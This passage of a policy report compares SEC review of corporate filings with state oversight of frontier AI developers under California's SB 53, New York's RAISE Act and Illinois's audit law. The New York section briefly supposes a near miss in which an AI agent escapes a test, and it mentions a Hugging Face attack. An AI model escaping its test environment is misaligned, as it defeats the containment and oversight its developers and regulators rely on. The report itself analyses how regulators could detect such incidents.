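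The committee's staff found that in the decade before Enron collapsed, the SEC had reviewed the company's annual reports for 1991, 1995, 1996 and 1997. The review of the 1996 report took three days and produced no comments. SEC staff finished the last of these reviews in February 1999 and never reviewed the reports for 1998, 1999 or 2000.

Enron's report for 2000 raised some obvious questions. Footnote 16 described deals between Enron and an unnamed "related party", which turned out to be a partnership controlled by Enron's chief financial officer. In one deal, Enron sold the partnership unused fiber-optic capacity for $100 million and recorded $67 million of that as profit. Even without suspecting fraud, a reviewer could have asked who the buyer was and why it had paid three times what the capacity cost Enron.

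It is less clear that a review would have saved investors much money. Enron filed that report in April 2001, and the committee's staff thought that a review on the usual timetable could have done little more than hasten the collapse. The report for 1999, filed a year earlier, had a shorter version of the footnote and would have been a better opportunity. A review could also miss the problem entirely. SEC staff sent 15 comments on Enron's accounts for 1997, which already contained false figures, but none of the comments touched on the fraud.

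An earlier exchange with Enron shows the value of following up. In 1992 SEC staff allowed the company to record the expected profits from gas contracts as soon as it signed them, because Enron had assured the staff that it would base the values on objective data. The SEC had no procedure for checking whether Enron kept its word. By 2000, profits that Enron had recorded but not yet received made up more than half of its reported pre-tax profit.

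Enron's reports were public, so journalists and analysts could read them as well as the SEC. In September 2000 a journalist pointed out that Enron would have lost money in the second quarter of that year without its unrealized gains, but the journalist could not make Enron explain itself. All 15 analysts who followed the company for major Wall Street firms were recommending its shares when the scandal broke, and ten still were three weeks later. They had the expertise to read the accounts critically, but their employers wanted Enron's investment banking business, which gave the analysts a financial reason not to.

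### The duty in section 408

Congress responded to Enron and other accounting scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. Section 408 of the act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Enhanced review of periodic disclosures by issuers* (2002), is less than a page long and does three things.

It first requires the SEC to review listed companies' disclosures "on a regular and systematic basis for the protection of investors", and each review must include the company's financial statements. It then lists what the SEC must consider when it schedules reviews:

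- whether a company has had to make material corrections to its past results
- whether its share price is unusually volatile
- whether it is among the largest companies by market value
- whether it is an emerging company whose share price is out of line with its earnings
- whether its operations significantly affect an important sector of the economy
- anything else the SEC considers relevant

Finally, it sets a floor. The SEC may not review any reporting company less often than once every three years.

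Combining risk factors with a minimum is sensible because the risk factors let staff concentrate on the companies most likely to cause harm, while the minimum stops them from ignoring the rest. When many new companies go public, as they did in 2000, the SEC can now cut back only on reviews beyond the minimum.

However, Section 408 does not specify what a review must cover beyond the financial statements. It also does not require staff to record their conclusions, send the company questions, or publish anything. The statute therefore sets the deadline required for a minimal review duty, but the recorded result comes from the SEC's own procedures.

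The three-year limit would not have caught Enron in time either, because SEC staff had finished a review in February 1999 and the next would not have been due until 2002, after the bankruptcy. The risk factors would have helped more, since Enron was very large and dominated energy trading. SEC staff told the committee that they would not have selected Enron's report for 2000 for review under the criteria they used at the time.

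The three-year minimum looked difficult to meet at first. Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC, told CFO magazine that reviewing one filing in three would take at least 50 more accountants. The minimum has since become much easier to meet because the number of companies filing annual reports has fallen by about half, from more than 14,000 in 2001 to about 7,400 today.

### One annual report, from selection to publication

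Consider an invented company that makes medical scanners and reports that its revenue rose 40% last year.

**Selection.** Each year staff list the companies due for a required review and those they could choose to review early. The scanner company may be on the first list because its three years are nearly up, or staff may pick it from the second because of its sudden growth, but it will not know which. The SEC keeps its selection criteria secret, apart from the factors in section 408, to preserve what its *Filing Review Process* (2019) calls the "integrity and effectiveness" of the process.

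**Screening and scope.** The report goes to one of nine offices that specialize in particular industries. Staff there first identify issues for the reviewers to consider. The review can cover the whole document, only the financial statements and related discussion, or one or two specific issues. Full reviews of annual reports are rare.

**Reading.** A supervisor assigns an examiner and usually a second person to check the examiner's work. For the scanner company, both would probably be accountants. They compare the report with accounting standards, disclosure rules and the company's other recent filings. They notice that the report does not explain when the company records a sale. If the company counts revenue when a scanner leaves the factory, rather than when a hospital accepts it, some of the 40% growth may come from machines that hospitals could still send back.

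Staff send the company a **comment letter** if they believe more information could matter to someone deciding whether to invest. They might ask the scanner company when it records revenue and why that complies with the accounting standard. The letter lists the reviewers' names and phone numbers so the company can call to ask what a question means. Many reviews end without a letter because staff find nothing worth asking about.

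The company normally answers each staff comment in writing. A good explanation may resolve the comment, but staff can also send further questions, ask the company to amend its report, or ask it to disclose more in future reports. If the company disagrees, it can ask the head of the office to reconsider and can take the dispute as high as the division's director.

When a company has resolved all of the SEC staff's comments, the staff send it a letter confirming that the review is complete. The SEC publishes its letters and the company's replies in its online database no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends. Investors therefore cannot see the questions during the review, but other companies can later learn what the SEC expects, and outsiders can judge whether the staff accepted a weak answer.

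In this report's terms, the process is an adequacy review with very little verification. Staff would notice that the scanner company had not explained its policy on recording sales, but they would not visit its warehouse to check whether the machines had left. If the company described a proper policy and then broke it, a routine review would probably miss it. The SEC warns that its review is "not a guarantee that the disclosure is complete and accurate" and that the company remains responsible for what it files.

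SEC staff do not judge whether a company is a good investment, so a business with very poor prospects can pass a review if it describes them honestly. A reviewer who treated a frontier AI framework the same way would check whether the developer had clearly explained its risks and safeguards, but would not decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. This would make the reviewer's job easier and less controversial, but an inadequate safety plan could pass if it were clearly written.

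The SEC has more leverage over a company when it wants to sell new securities than when it files an annual report. An annual report is already public when staff review it, but a sale of new securities often cannot go ahead until the SEC declares the company's paperwork effective. In September 1998, staff sent Enron comments on its 1997 annual report, and Enron had not replied by the following January. On January 12, it filed to sell more securities. Staff told Enron that the filing would not take effect until the company had resolved the comments, and Enron's reply was dated January 14. State officials have no similar leverage over AI developers, which do not need their approval to release a model.

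### How many reports each employee reads

*Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review Program* (2025), by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, an auditor inside the agency, examines the review program. The program had just under 300 employees, mostly accountants and lawyers, and covered more than 7,400 companies. Reviewing each company once every three years requires about 2,470 reviews a year, or about eight per employee.

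SEC staff completed 6,695 reviews of annual reports over fiscal years 2023 and 2024. That is about 3,350 a year, almost 900 above the minimum pace. Over the same two years they screened 9,531 filings about share offerings, mergers and other transactions, and reviewed 3,352 of them.

GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) reports that accountants in the program reviewed an average of 35 annual reports each in fiscal year 2024, or about one every seven working days. This is much higher than the average of eight across all 300 employees, partly because those employees include lawyers, managers and support staff, and perhaps also because two people work on most reviews.

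Software might reduce some of the work. In 2022 a contractor recommended that the SEC use machine learning and AI to help assign filings, screen them and document reviews. Many of the contractor's recommendations were still under consideration in June 2025. Only 22% of the employees who answered a survey by the inspector general thought the process could be even partly automated. But when asked to explain, more than half of those who responded suggested tasks that could be automated, such as calculating financial ratios. They did not think software could replace professional judgment.

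### What the auditors found in 2025 and 2026

The SEC Office of Inspector General concluded that the SEC had met its three-year obligation in 2023 and 2024. The office mainly criticized staff for often failing to record why they had chosen a company for early review, or how they had decided which parts of a report to read.

Only one of the nine industry offices consistently recorded its reasons for early reviews. The auditors also examined 43 reviews of annual reports and found that staff had documented the scope of only about 40% of them. The sample was small and not random, so the true rate across the program may differ, but all nine offices had reviews with no documented scope. Without that record, a supervisor could not easily tell later whether staff had examined a doubtful item and accepted it or had never looked at it.

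Incomplete guidance was part of the cause. The division drafted instructions on the risk factors in May 2017 but had not finalized them eight years later. The draft covered only market value, not the other five factors. For example, staff had no agreed definition of "significant volatility" in a share price. Managers replied that the heads of the industry offices had extensive experience of choosing companies. That may well be true, but the division loses that experience when they leave.

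The division had not finalized its interpretation of the three-year minimum either. It counts by government fiscal year, which begins in October, and considers the duty met if it reviews a company at least once in any three consecutive fiscal years. A company reviewed in October 2022, at the start of fiscal year 2023, might therefore not be reviewed again until September 2026, at the end of fiscal year 2026. The interpretation makes planning easier, and the auditors did not object to it, but it allows a gap of almost four years even though the law sets the minimum at "once every 3 years".

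The division accepted all three of the inspector general's recommendations. It promised to formalize its reading of section 408 by November 2025, to consider a plan for staff losses by December, and to require staff to record their reasons for early reviews by February 2026. But it said the findings did not point to "any material issues with the overall effectiveness" of its controls or procedures, as Ho reports in *SEC IG Urges Better Guidance, Documentation for Selecting Company Filings for Review*.

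Planning for staff losses had become urgent. Between February 2025 and the audit's publication that August, 27 of the program's 299 employees left or agreed to leave, many of them under federal programs to shrink the workforce. With 272 employees, meeting the legal minimum requires about nine reviews per employee instead of eight, which is manageable. But more than a third of the staff had been eligible for retirement or early retirement in February, so the losses could grow. In March 2025, the SEC also made it easier for private companies to submit draft paperwork for share offerings, and the auditors warned that more offerings could leave less time for early reviews of annual reports. The SEC had faced much the same problem in 2000, when it had no legal minimum to meet.

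GAO also reported in March 2026 that the division had no documented way for supervisors to check that staff were following review procedures, even though the division had identified failure to follow them as one of its highest risks. Supervisors oversaw the work informally, and in about 40% of reviews the second reader was a supervisor. In the others, the second reader was a colleague, and the division's manual did not fully explain what that colleague should check. Officials argued that supervisors could not approve every step of thousands of reviews. GAO answered that they could check a sample or concentrate on the riskiest reviews. The SEC agreed to establish and test formal checks.

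GAO examined the program because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the SEC to assess its own supervision every year and GAO to examine it at least every three years. In all 14 of its annual assessments up to 2025, the SEC concluded that its controls were effective. Without GAO, Congress would have had only these self-assessments. The SEC Office of Inspector General has also continued to audit how the agency reviews disclosures. Its May 2026 report, *Opportunities Exist to Strengthen Investment Management's Disclosure Review Program*, covers a different division, which oversees investment funds.

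### What SEC reviewers can take for granted

An SEC accountant can review an annual report in days because other people have already done much of the work.

Accounting standards are the most important example. They define terms such as revenue and debt and specify how to calculate them, so the accountant reading about scanner sales can point to the rule that applies. If the rule is unclear, the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant can interpret it. Companies also use the same standards every year, which makes it easier to notice when a company's figures look odd compared with its competitors' or its own past results. AI frameworks have no such shared measures, so a reviewer comparing two of them might not be able to tell whether one company was more cautious or just used a harder test.

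Outside auditors examine a company's accounts before the SEC sees them. They test a sample of transactions against the company's records, so SEC staff can focus on what the company has disclosed and how clearly. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois will require outside audits.

The SEC also requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. In June 2002, after Enron collapsed, it ordered these officers at the 947 largest US companies to certify their recent filings, and it adopted the current rules that August. An executive who has to sign a report has a personal reason to ask subordinates whether it is true. SB 53 does not require a named executive to certify a developer's framework or its internal-use risk summaries.

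SEC reviewers benefit from the agency's structure too. Companies file their reports in one public database, so staff do not need to search for them or work out which companies failed to file. The SEC's Division of Enforcement can investigate suspected violations, and the agency can bring civil cases itself. Cal OES has neither a central collection of frameworks nor the power to sue.

These supports can fail, as they did at Enron. Enron's accounts followed the outward form of the accounting standards, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved them. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, including $27 million for consulting, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. It had warned Enron's directors that some of the accounting was high-risk, but investors never heard the warning. SEC staff had relied on auditors to catch problems that the SEC's own reviews were not designed to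 find.

Frontier AI could get some of these supports sooner than others. Accounting standards took decades to develop, and researchers still disagree about how to measure many of the dangers that frameworks cover. A state could require an executive's signature much sooner, because the executive would only have to vouch for what the company already claims.

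## What SEC reviews have been shown to change

The three-year minimum ensures that SEC staff look at every listed company's disclosures, but it doesn't ensure that companies do anything differently as a result. Since 2004, the SEC has published its comment letters and companies' replies, which lets researchers test whether reviews change what companies do. Most have measured what companies disclose and how investors react, since both leave a public record. Misconduct often leaves no public record until someone discovers it, so there is much less evidence on whether reviews prevent it.

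### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing companies that received a comment letter with companies that did not can mislead, because SEC staff look for signs of trouble when choosing companies, so those that receive letters already differ from the rest. Edmonds (2011) found that share prices reflected future profits less well at companies that received letters, which suggests that investors had poorer information about them. A researcher who ignored how staff choose companies might conclude that letters make disclosures worse.

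Comparing the same company before and after a letter can instead overstate the letter's effect. If staff pick a company because of an unusually bad report, its next report will probably be better even without a letter. Staff may also pick companies for reasons outsiders would not expect. Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, found that politically connected companies were more likely to go through a comment-letter review, although earlier research had found them less likely to face enforcement action.

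Researchers also can't see every review. George Mason University's *How Investors Profit from 'Private' SEC Correspondence* (2022) cites an estimate that only about half of reviews lead to a letter. A company without a letter may therefore have passed a review or never had one.

*How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities* (Gunny and Hermis, 2019) examines 26,620 annual reports for 2005 to 2013, of which 28% drew a comment letter. About 71% of the reports came from companies whose financial year ends in December, so they reached the SEC during its busiest season. In the raw figures, these companies received more letters than the others. But they also tend to be larger, and the SEC reviews large companies more often. After the researchers allowed for this, the December companies received fewer letters than the others.

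The researchers use a bivariate probit model, which jointly estimates the chance that staff review a report and the chance that they send a letter after reviewing it. The model works only if the researchers correctly identify features of a company that affect one step and not the other. The SEC could remove much of the doubt by choosing some of its early reviews at random, which would give researchers a fair comparison group.

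### What companies change after a letter

The most direct evidence that SEC reviews change disclosures is that companies amend their filings in response. Johnston and Petacchi (2017), in *Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting*, found that more than 17% of the cases they examined led to an amended filing. The review fairly clearly caused these changes, because the company altered the document after SEC staff asked a question about it.

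It is harder to tell whether the new version is more useful to investors. Johnston and Petacchi used two common measures. One is the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share, which tends to widen when traders fear the other side knows more than they do. The other is how much the share price moves when a company announces unexpectedly high or low profits. A larger move suggests investors trust the figures more.

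After reviews, spreads narrowed and prices responded more strongly. But Johnston and Petacchi found no change in what companies disclosed voluntarily, so the letters do not seem to have made companies more open in general. Some of the improvement might have happened without a letter, for the reasons above.

Ehinger, who studied SEC comments about income tax, cites *SEC comment letters and firm disclosure* (Bozanic, Dietrich and Johnson, 2017) as further evidence that the letters generally improve the information investors have. Ehinger also describes work by Robinson, Xue and Yu (2011), who found that companies fixed gaps in their disclosures about pay after SEC staff pointed them out by letter. This shows that companies do what the staff ask, but a company can fill a gap with a paragraph that gives investors very little information.

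Mergers offer a tougher test because buyers and sellers can gain or lose money depending on what the documents contain. *The Role of External Regulators in Mergers and Acquisitions* found that the parties were more likely to revise a deal's price, and to complete the deal, if the SEC had sent comments. The paper attributes this partly to new information in the amended documents. The reviews also delayed the deals. However, SEC staff may comment more on complicated deals, whose prices might have changed anyway.

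Letters can also make companies less open. SEC staff sometimes compare a filing with what executives told investors in a voluntary conference call, which is a sensible way to find contradictions. But Li, Rogo and colleagues (2023), in *The SEC's Use of Voluntary Disclosure for the Oversight of Mandatory Disclosure*, found that companies cut back on voluntary disclosure after the SEC quoted their calls.

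### Companies that received no letter

A letter to one company can influence others that read it. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, used software to measure how much companies changed the wording of their risk factors from year to year. Risk factors are the section of an annual report where a company describes what could go wrong, and like most of an AI framework, they are prose rather than figures. Companies that had received no letter changed their risk factors after the SEC wrote to a leading company or other peers in their industry.

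This design avoids part of the selection problem, since the SEC had not written to the companies whose text changed. Its main weakness is that one event can affect a whole industry. If hackers attack several retailers, SEC staff may ask the largest one about cybersecurity while its rivals rewrite their risk factors because of the attacks. Measuring changes in wording also can't show whether the new text is more informative.

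SEC comment letters can also affect other companies through auditors, because one audit firm sees the letters sent to many of its clients. *The spillover effect of SEC comment letters through audit firms* examines goodwill, the amount a company paid for another business beyond the value of that business's identifiable assets. When the business turns out to be worth less than expected, the company should write the goodwill down. Companies that probably needed a write-down but had received no letter about goodwill were more likely to take one if their audit firm had seen such a letter to another client. A write-down lowers reported profit, so in this case the spillover changed companies' accounts as well as the wording of their disclosures.

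If these spillovers are real, comparisons between companies with and without letters understate what reviews achieve, because the companies without letters improve too.

### Whether it matters that the letters are public

The SEC did not routinely publish its letters before 2004. Miguel Duro, Jonas Heese and Gaizka Ormazabal used the policy change to test whether publication matters, and summarized their results for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They studied letters about annual reports from 1998 to 2013, obtaining the earlier ones through freedom-of-information requests.

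For each review, the researchers measured how strongly the company's share price responded to profit announcements in the 360 days before the review began and the 360 days after. They compared the change around public reviews with the change around private ones. This difference-in-differences design removes any lasting difference between the two groups of companies. The response grew by about 10% around public reviews, but the researchers found no significant change around private ones.

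One explanation is that managers take a question more seriously when investors will see the answer. Consistent with this, Duro and colleagues found stronger effects after more substantive letters and at companies with more long-term institutional investors, who tend to watch financial reports closely. But the SEC's staff may also have worked harder once outsiders could judge them. After 2004 their letters became shorter and covered fewer topics, and more supervisors took part. The researchers could not establish how much this contributed to the effects.

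The study's main weakness is its timing. Most of the private reviews took place before or shortly after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms of 2002, and companies may have become more responsive to all regulators in those years. Even so, the result is a reason for concern about confidential filings, such as the internal-use risk summaries that AI developers send to Cal OES, because a private letter may have much less effect than a public one.

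Publishing the letters also helps other people to act. Hutton, Shu and Zheng analyzed data from 1997 to 2015 and found more overlap between the companies the SEC acted against and those that shareholders sued once the letters were public (Boston College, *Greater SEC transparency leads to better enforcement and worthier shareholder suits*, 2021). Such lawsuits can penalize companies in a way that a letter alone does not. However, the overlap could also reflect the SEC and shareholders responding to the same bad news.

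The SEC publishes a letter only after the review ends, and some investors seem to benefit from the delay. George Mason University describes research that found mutual funds sold unusually large amounts of a company's shares while the letter was still private. The more the funds sold, the better they did over the 45 days after the SEC sent the letter. The funds may have heard about the letter, or they may have noticed the same problems the SEC's staff did.

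Newer work covers companies that are already listed and want to sell more shares. In George Mason University's *Is the SEC slow-releasing market-moving information?* (2026), Koo and two co-authors treat comment letters on these sales as a rich source of information and suggest that the SEC could share it with investors more effectively. Faster publication would help buyers value the shares, but it might also make companies more guarded in their replies.

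### What happens when reviewers are overloaded

Two studies of overloaded SEC staff have partly different findings. Gunny and Hermis studied the rush of filings that follows every December year-end. Staff were slightly less likely to send a letter about a report filed during the rush, but the letters they sent were more likely to concern revenue or to lead the company to correct its accounts. Busy staff seem to have concentrated on the most serious problems.

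They also took longer. On average, 152 days passed between a company's annual report and the first letter about it. The researchers estimate that the rush added about 47 days for the very smallest companies and less for larger ones. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the extra delay at about 17 days for a company of average size.

Gunny and Hermis tested whether busy SEC staff missed serious errors, using a December year-end as a sign that a company's reviewer was busy. They took 16,249 reports that the SEC had probably reviewed and counted later corrections that the SEC had not prompted. These were no more common among companies with December year-ends. That is reassuring, but the test can count only errors that somebody eventually found, and the year-end date is a crude measure of a reviewer's workload.

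*Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality* (Ege, Glenn and Robinson, 2020) examined surges in share offerings and mergers, which the SEC must also review but which arrive unpredictably. During unusually large surges, the quality of SEC letters about annual reports fell. Share prices also responded less to profits in the quarter after these reviews ended, and the gap between what insiders and outside investors knew seemed to grow. One weakness is that companies tend to sell shares when markets are rising, and investors may react differently to profits at such times regardless of what the SEC does.

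The two results are compatible if predictability matters. The SEC knows when the annual rush will come and can prepare for it, and a former employee told Gunny and Hermis that its offices hired temporary staff. It can't hire accountants at such short notice when mergers surge. Another possibility is that staff under pressure still catch the worst errors, which is what Gunny and Hermis measured, but write weaker letters about everything else.

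The SEC is meeting its three-year minimum, but overloaded staff can still do each review less carefully, so the recent loss of staff is a concern. *Shadow SEC Statement No. 7* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) warned that turnover, vacancies and the loss of experienced people had made disclosure review harder.

Staff experience matters because reviews depend heavily on who does them. In *Styles of regulators*, Do and Zhang (2017) collected information on individual SEC staff members and found that their personal styles had a "surprisingly large" effect on the content of letters, the cost to companies of dealing with them, and the quality of later financial reports. Two companies with the same weakness could therefore get quite different letters.

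Filings that are easier to read by software or to compare can save reviewers some effort. The SEC requires companies to tag the figures in their reports so that software can read them. Xu (2024), in *Do Machine-Readable Disclosures Facilitate Regulatory Scrutiny?*, compared companies that had to adopt the latest tagging format with companies that did not. The SEC became more likely to send letters to the first group, especially in its busy season, and the letters covered more topics. *Does Financial Statement Comparability Facilitate SEC Oversight?* reports that staff were more likely to question poor accounting when a company's statements were easy to compare with other companies' statements. The benefit was greatest when staff were stretched.

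### How many other people read the reports

An official reader would matter less if investors read annual reports carefully. Loughran and McDonald counted requests to the SEC's online database from 2003 to 2012 in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (2017). Investors requested the average listed company's annual report only 28.4 times on the day it appeared and the day after. The median company's report received nine requests on the first day, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports?* (2018).

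These figures understate how many people read the reports. Li and Sun, in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*, point out that the database's logs miss anyone who uses Bloomberg, Yahoo Finance or a company's own website. Researchers must also separate human readers from software that downloads filings automatically. *Using the EDGAR Log File Data Set* shows that different methods for this can give results that differ by up to 27% for annual reports. The data also end in 2012, long before an investor could ask an AI model to read a report.

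A few readers may be enough if one is an expert who publishes her findings. But nine requests may not include one from an expert, and official review adds the most at companies with the fewest outside readers. Leading AI developers have far more outside readers than an obscure manufacturer, at least for the documents they publish.

The SEC's own letters have a limited audience too. *Textual Classification of SEC Comment Letters* (Ryans, 2016) notes that journalists and analysts rarely cite them. *Retail Investors' Trades Around Comment Letter Disclosures* (Brownen-Trinh, 2025) explains that ordinary investors have trouble finding and interpreting the letters because the letters appear unexpectedly and follow no standard format.

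Publication can make reviews more effective even when few people read the letters, because a few large shareholders can put pressure on a company and managers may prepare for critical readers even if there turn out to be none. Some letters do get noticed. Gunny and Hermis cite research by Dechow and colleagues, who found that share prices fell and insiders sold more shares around the publication of letters about revenue.

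### Words, accounts and conduct

A skeptic could accept most of these results and still doubt that reviews achieve much. Duro and colleagues found that companies wrote longer narratives after public reviews, but the companies' lawyers might only have added cautious paragraphs to satisfy the SEC. Reviews have also missed major frauds, including Enron's.

SEC comment letters do not prompt most corrections, even ordinary ones. In Gunny and Hermis's sample, companies announced corrections to past accounts in about 9% of the company-years studied, or roughly 2,450 times. The researchers traced 303 corrections to comment letters. The two counts are not perfectly comparable, but they suggest that letters prompted only about one correction in eight. SEC reviewers may have been unable to find many of the other errors without access to the companies' records.

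Reviews seem to do more than add words to disclosures. Investors' reactions also changed, and merger partners revised their prices. Duro and colleagues also found that companies relied less on discretionary accruals (adjustments to profit that depend on managers' judgment) and were less likely to have to correct their accounts later. Together, the studies give fairly good evidence that reviews improve what companies disclose, particularly when the letters are public, and some evidence that reviews improve the accounts.

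There is much less evidence on how companies behave than on how they report. The most encouraging example is tax. Tom Kubick and colleagues studied companies that had received SEC comment letters about tax since 2004 and found that they later disclosed more about their taxes and paid more cash to the tax authorities (reported in Diepenbrock 2017, *SEC comment letters improved disclosures and tax payments, study finds*). The SEC doesn't collect taxes, so the letters may have made the companies worry that someone else would look more closely. But if SEC staff had picked companies with unusually low tax payments, some of the increase would have happened anyway.

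*The Switch Up* (Cunningham, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) found a less welcome change in how companies raise their reported profits. After a comment letter, companies relied less on accounting adjustments, such as assuming that more customers will pay their bills. On average, they relied more on changes to the business itself, such as postponing research or advertising until the next year. The switch was smaller at companies with many institutional investors.

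The reviews worked as intended on the accounts, which SEC staff could check against accounting standards. But a company could delay useful research to improve this year's profit and describe the lower spending accurately in its annual report. That delay may harm its shareholders more than an optimistic assumption about unpaid bills would.

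## New York and Illinois: a state office and outside auditors as readers

SEC staff read what companies report, and outside auditors check the records behind it. New York and Illinois have each adopted one part of this arrangement for frontier AI. New York has set up a state office, DIGIT, to receive developers' filings, and Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors. Both laws take effect in January 2027, and the Illinois audits start a year later, so neither approach has a track record.

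### What DIGIT must read

DIGIT belongs to the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. The final wording of the RAISE Act, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives the office these duties and powers:

| Filing | What DIGIT must do | What DIGIT may do |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Publish a list of the developers that have registered | Fine a developer that does not register or gives false information |
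| Frontier AI framework | Nothing | Read it online; consider a rule making developers send it in |
| Transparency report | Nothing | Read it online |
| Internal-use risk summary | Receive it securely, limit access, and consider sending it to the attorney general | Read it; send it to other parts of government |
| Incident report from a developer | Review it, and consider sending it to the attorney general | Send it to other parts of government |
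| Incident report from the public | Provide a way to submit it, and consider sending it to the attorney general | Review it; send it to other parts of government |

Developers' incident reports are the only filings that DIGIT has an express duty to review. As in California, the law does not define "review", set a deadline for it or require officials to record their conclusions.

The deadlines for developers are much stricter. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it can't wait to finish its own investigation. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. But DIGIT could take months to open the 72-hour report without missing any deadline in the Act.

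The shorter deadline would probably not have brought the Hugging Face attack to the state's attention, because New York defines a critical safety incident much as California does.

DIGIT may be able to close that gap, but Cal OES has no comparable power. DIGIT can adopt rules to implement the Act, and it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. A rule requiring developers to report near misses, such as an agent escaping a test without hurting anyone, might qualify. A developer could object that legislators deliberately chose a narrower definition, and a court might agree.

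### A possible duty to read the internal-use summaries

The Act does not require DIGIT to review internal-use risk summaries, but it provides that the office "shall consider" sending them to the attorney general where appropriate. Officials can hardly decide whether to send a summary without knowing what it contains, so a court might infer a duty to read it. That duty would be weak, because DIGIT could arguably comply by adopting a policy of forwarding every summary, and it would not have to record the reasons for its decisions.

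The clause still improves on California's law, whose provision on forwarding reports does not cover internal-use summaries. In New York, an official who notices that a summary contradicts the developer's public framework is clearly allowed to tell the office that can sue.

New York also gives DIGIT more control over when summaries arrive. They are due every three months by default, and a developer needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, DFS guidance requires each summary within 30 days after a calendar quarter ends. The first full quarter under the law ends on March 31, 2027, so most developers will probably file for it by the end of April.

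DIGIT will be able to notice if a large frontier developer doesn't submit a summary, because all of them must register. Each must file a statement giving its addresses, its main owners and three contact people, and must renew it at least every two years. These details contain no information about the safety of a model. The contacts are responsible for receiving the government's questions about the Act, although the Act does not expressly require the company to answer them.

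The registration portal opened on November 10, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and developers have until January 1 to register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to do so. After a hearing, DIGIT can itself impose the Act's penalty of $1,000 a day, which comes to $365,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to owe it. But the Act also bars an unregistered large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, which is a much more serious threat if the state can enforce it.

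Two other provisions keep DIGIT better informed than Cal OES. If the office lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of New York's, they must still send the office copies of their reports. DIGIT's annual report need only cover incidents that the office has *reviewed*, but it must also include any other information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. DIGIT could use that provision to publish how many internal-use summaries it received and how many it read. The first report is not due until January 2028.

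### Making developers pay for the office

Under the RAISE Act, DFS charges large frontier developers for the cost of administering the law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither earlier versions of the bill nor California's law included this provision.

Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budget includes $10.4 million to implement the Act, covering IT systems and a team to oversee compliance. That is about 17 times the $618,000 a year that California's governor requested for Cal OES. The comparison probably overstates New York's advantage, since building a portal is partly a one-time expense and the state has not said how much of the money is for staff. But if half of it paid for employees who cost $200,000 each, including benefits, DIGIT could employ 26 people. If ten developers registered,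 they would send DIGIT about 40 internal-use summaries a year.

The Act divides the cost "pro rata" but does not specify whether a developer's share depends on its revenue, its number of models or something else. If ten developers split $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $1 million. That would be about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller percentage for the largest developers.

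Funding review by charging developers helps protect it from budget cuts. Reading internal-use summaries produces few visible results, so lawmakers looking for savings might easily cut it if taxpayers were paying, but cutting work that developers fund saves taxpayers nothing. A future governor could still leave the office's positions empty.

AI companies fund the office, but they can't take their business to a more lenient regulator in New York, and DFS can pursue a company that doesn't pay. This should make the office less reluctant to upset them, though they will still have a reason to complain if its costs rise.

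### The first people at DIGIT

Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on September 21, a little over three months before the law takes effect. Gilman previously ran compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DFS employees with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and the state planned to hire more full-time staff in the following weeks and months (WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*).

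A compliance lawyer is a sensible first hire for an office that has to write rules, register companies and spot omissions in filings. But judging whether a test of a model's biology knowledge supports the developer's conclusion takes different training, so it will matter a great deal whether later hires include people who have run such tests.

### Reviews announced outside the statute

When Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said that DIGIT would "assess large frontier developers", according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. The final Act contains no general duty to evaluate them. Its provision for DFS to assess developers refers to billing them for their share of the costs.

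WRFA's account of the September announcement also describes an annual report on the incident reports received. DIGIT could publish that, but the law only requires the annual report to cover incident reports that DIGIT has reviewed.

The most ambitious promise is that the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks, as The Paypers reports. Hochul launched the center on November 10. The RAISE Act does not mention it, so either partner could drop the reviews without breaking that law.

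The center has money and expertise. Its initial $55 million consists of $30 million from a group of donors and $25 million from the state, according to SUNY (2026). It will bring together 80 experts and use the computers of Empire AI, a public-private consortium. Its interim directors are Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who oversees research at Columbia University (Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026)). Few state agencies could recruit a comparable group just to read frameworks.

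Access is a bigger problem. "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word," Hochul said when she launched the center. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its researchers could verify a developer's transparency report by testing the released model, but they could not do this for a model that a company uses only internally.

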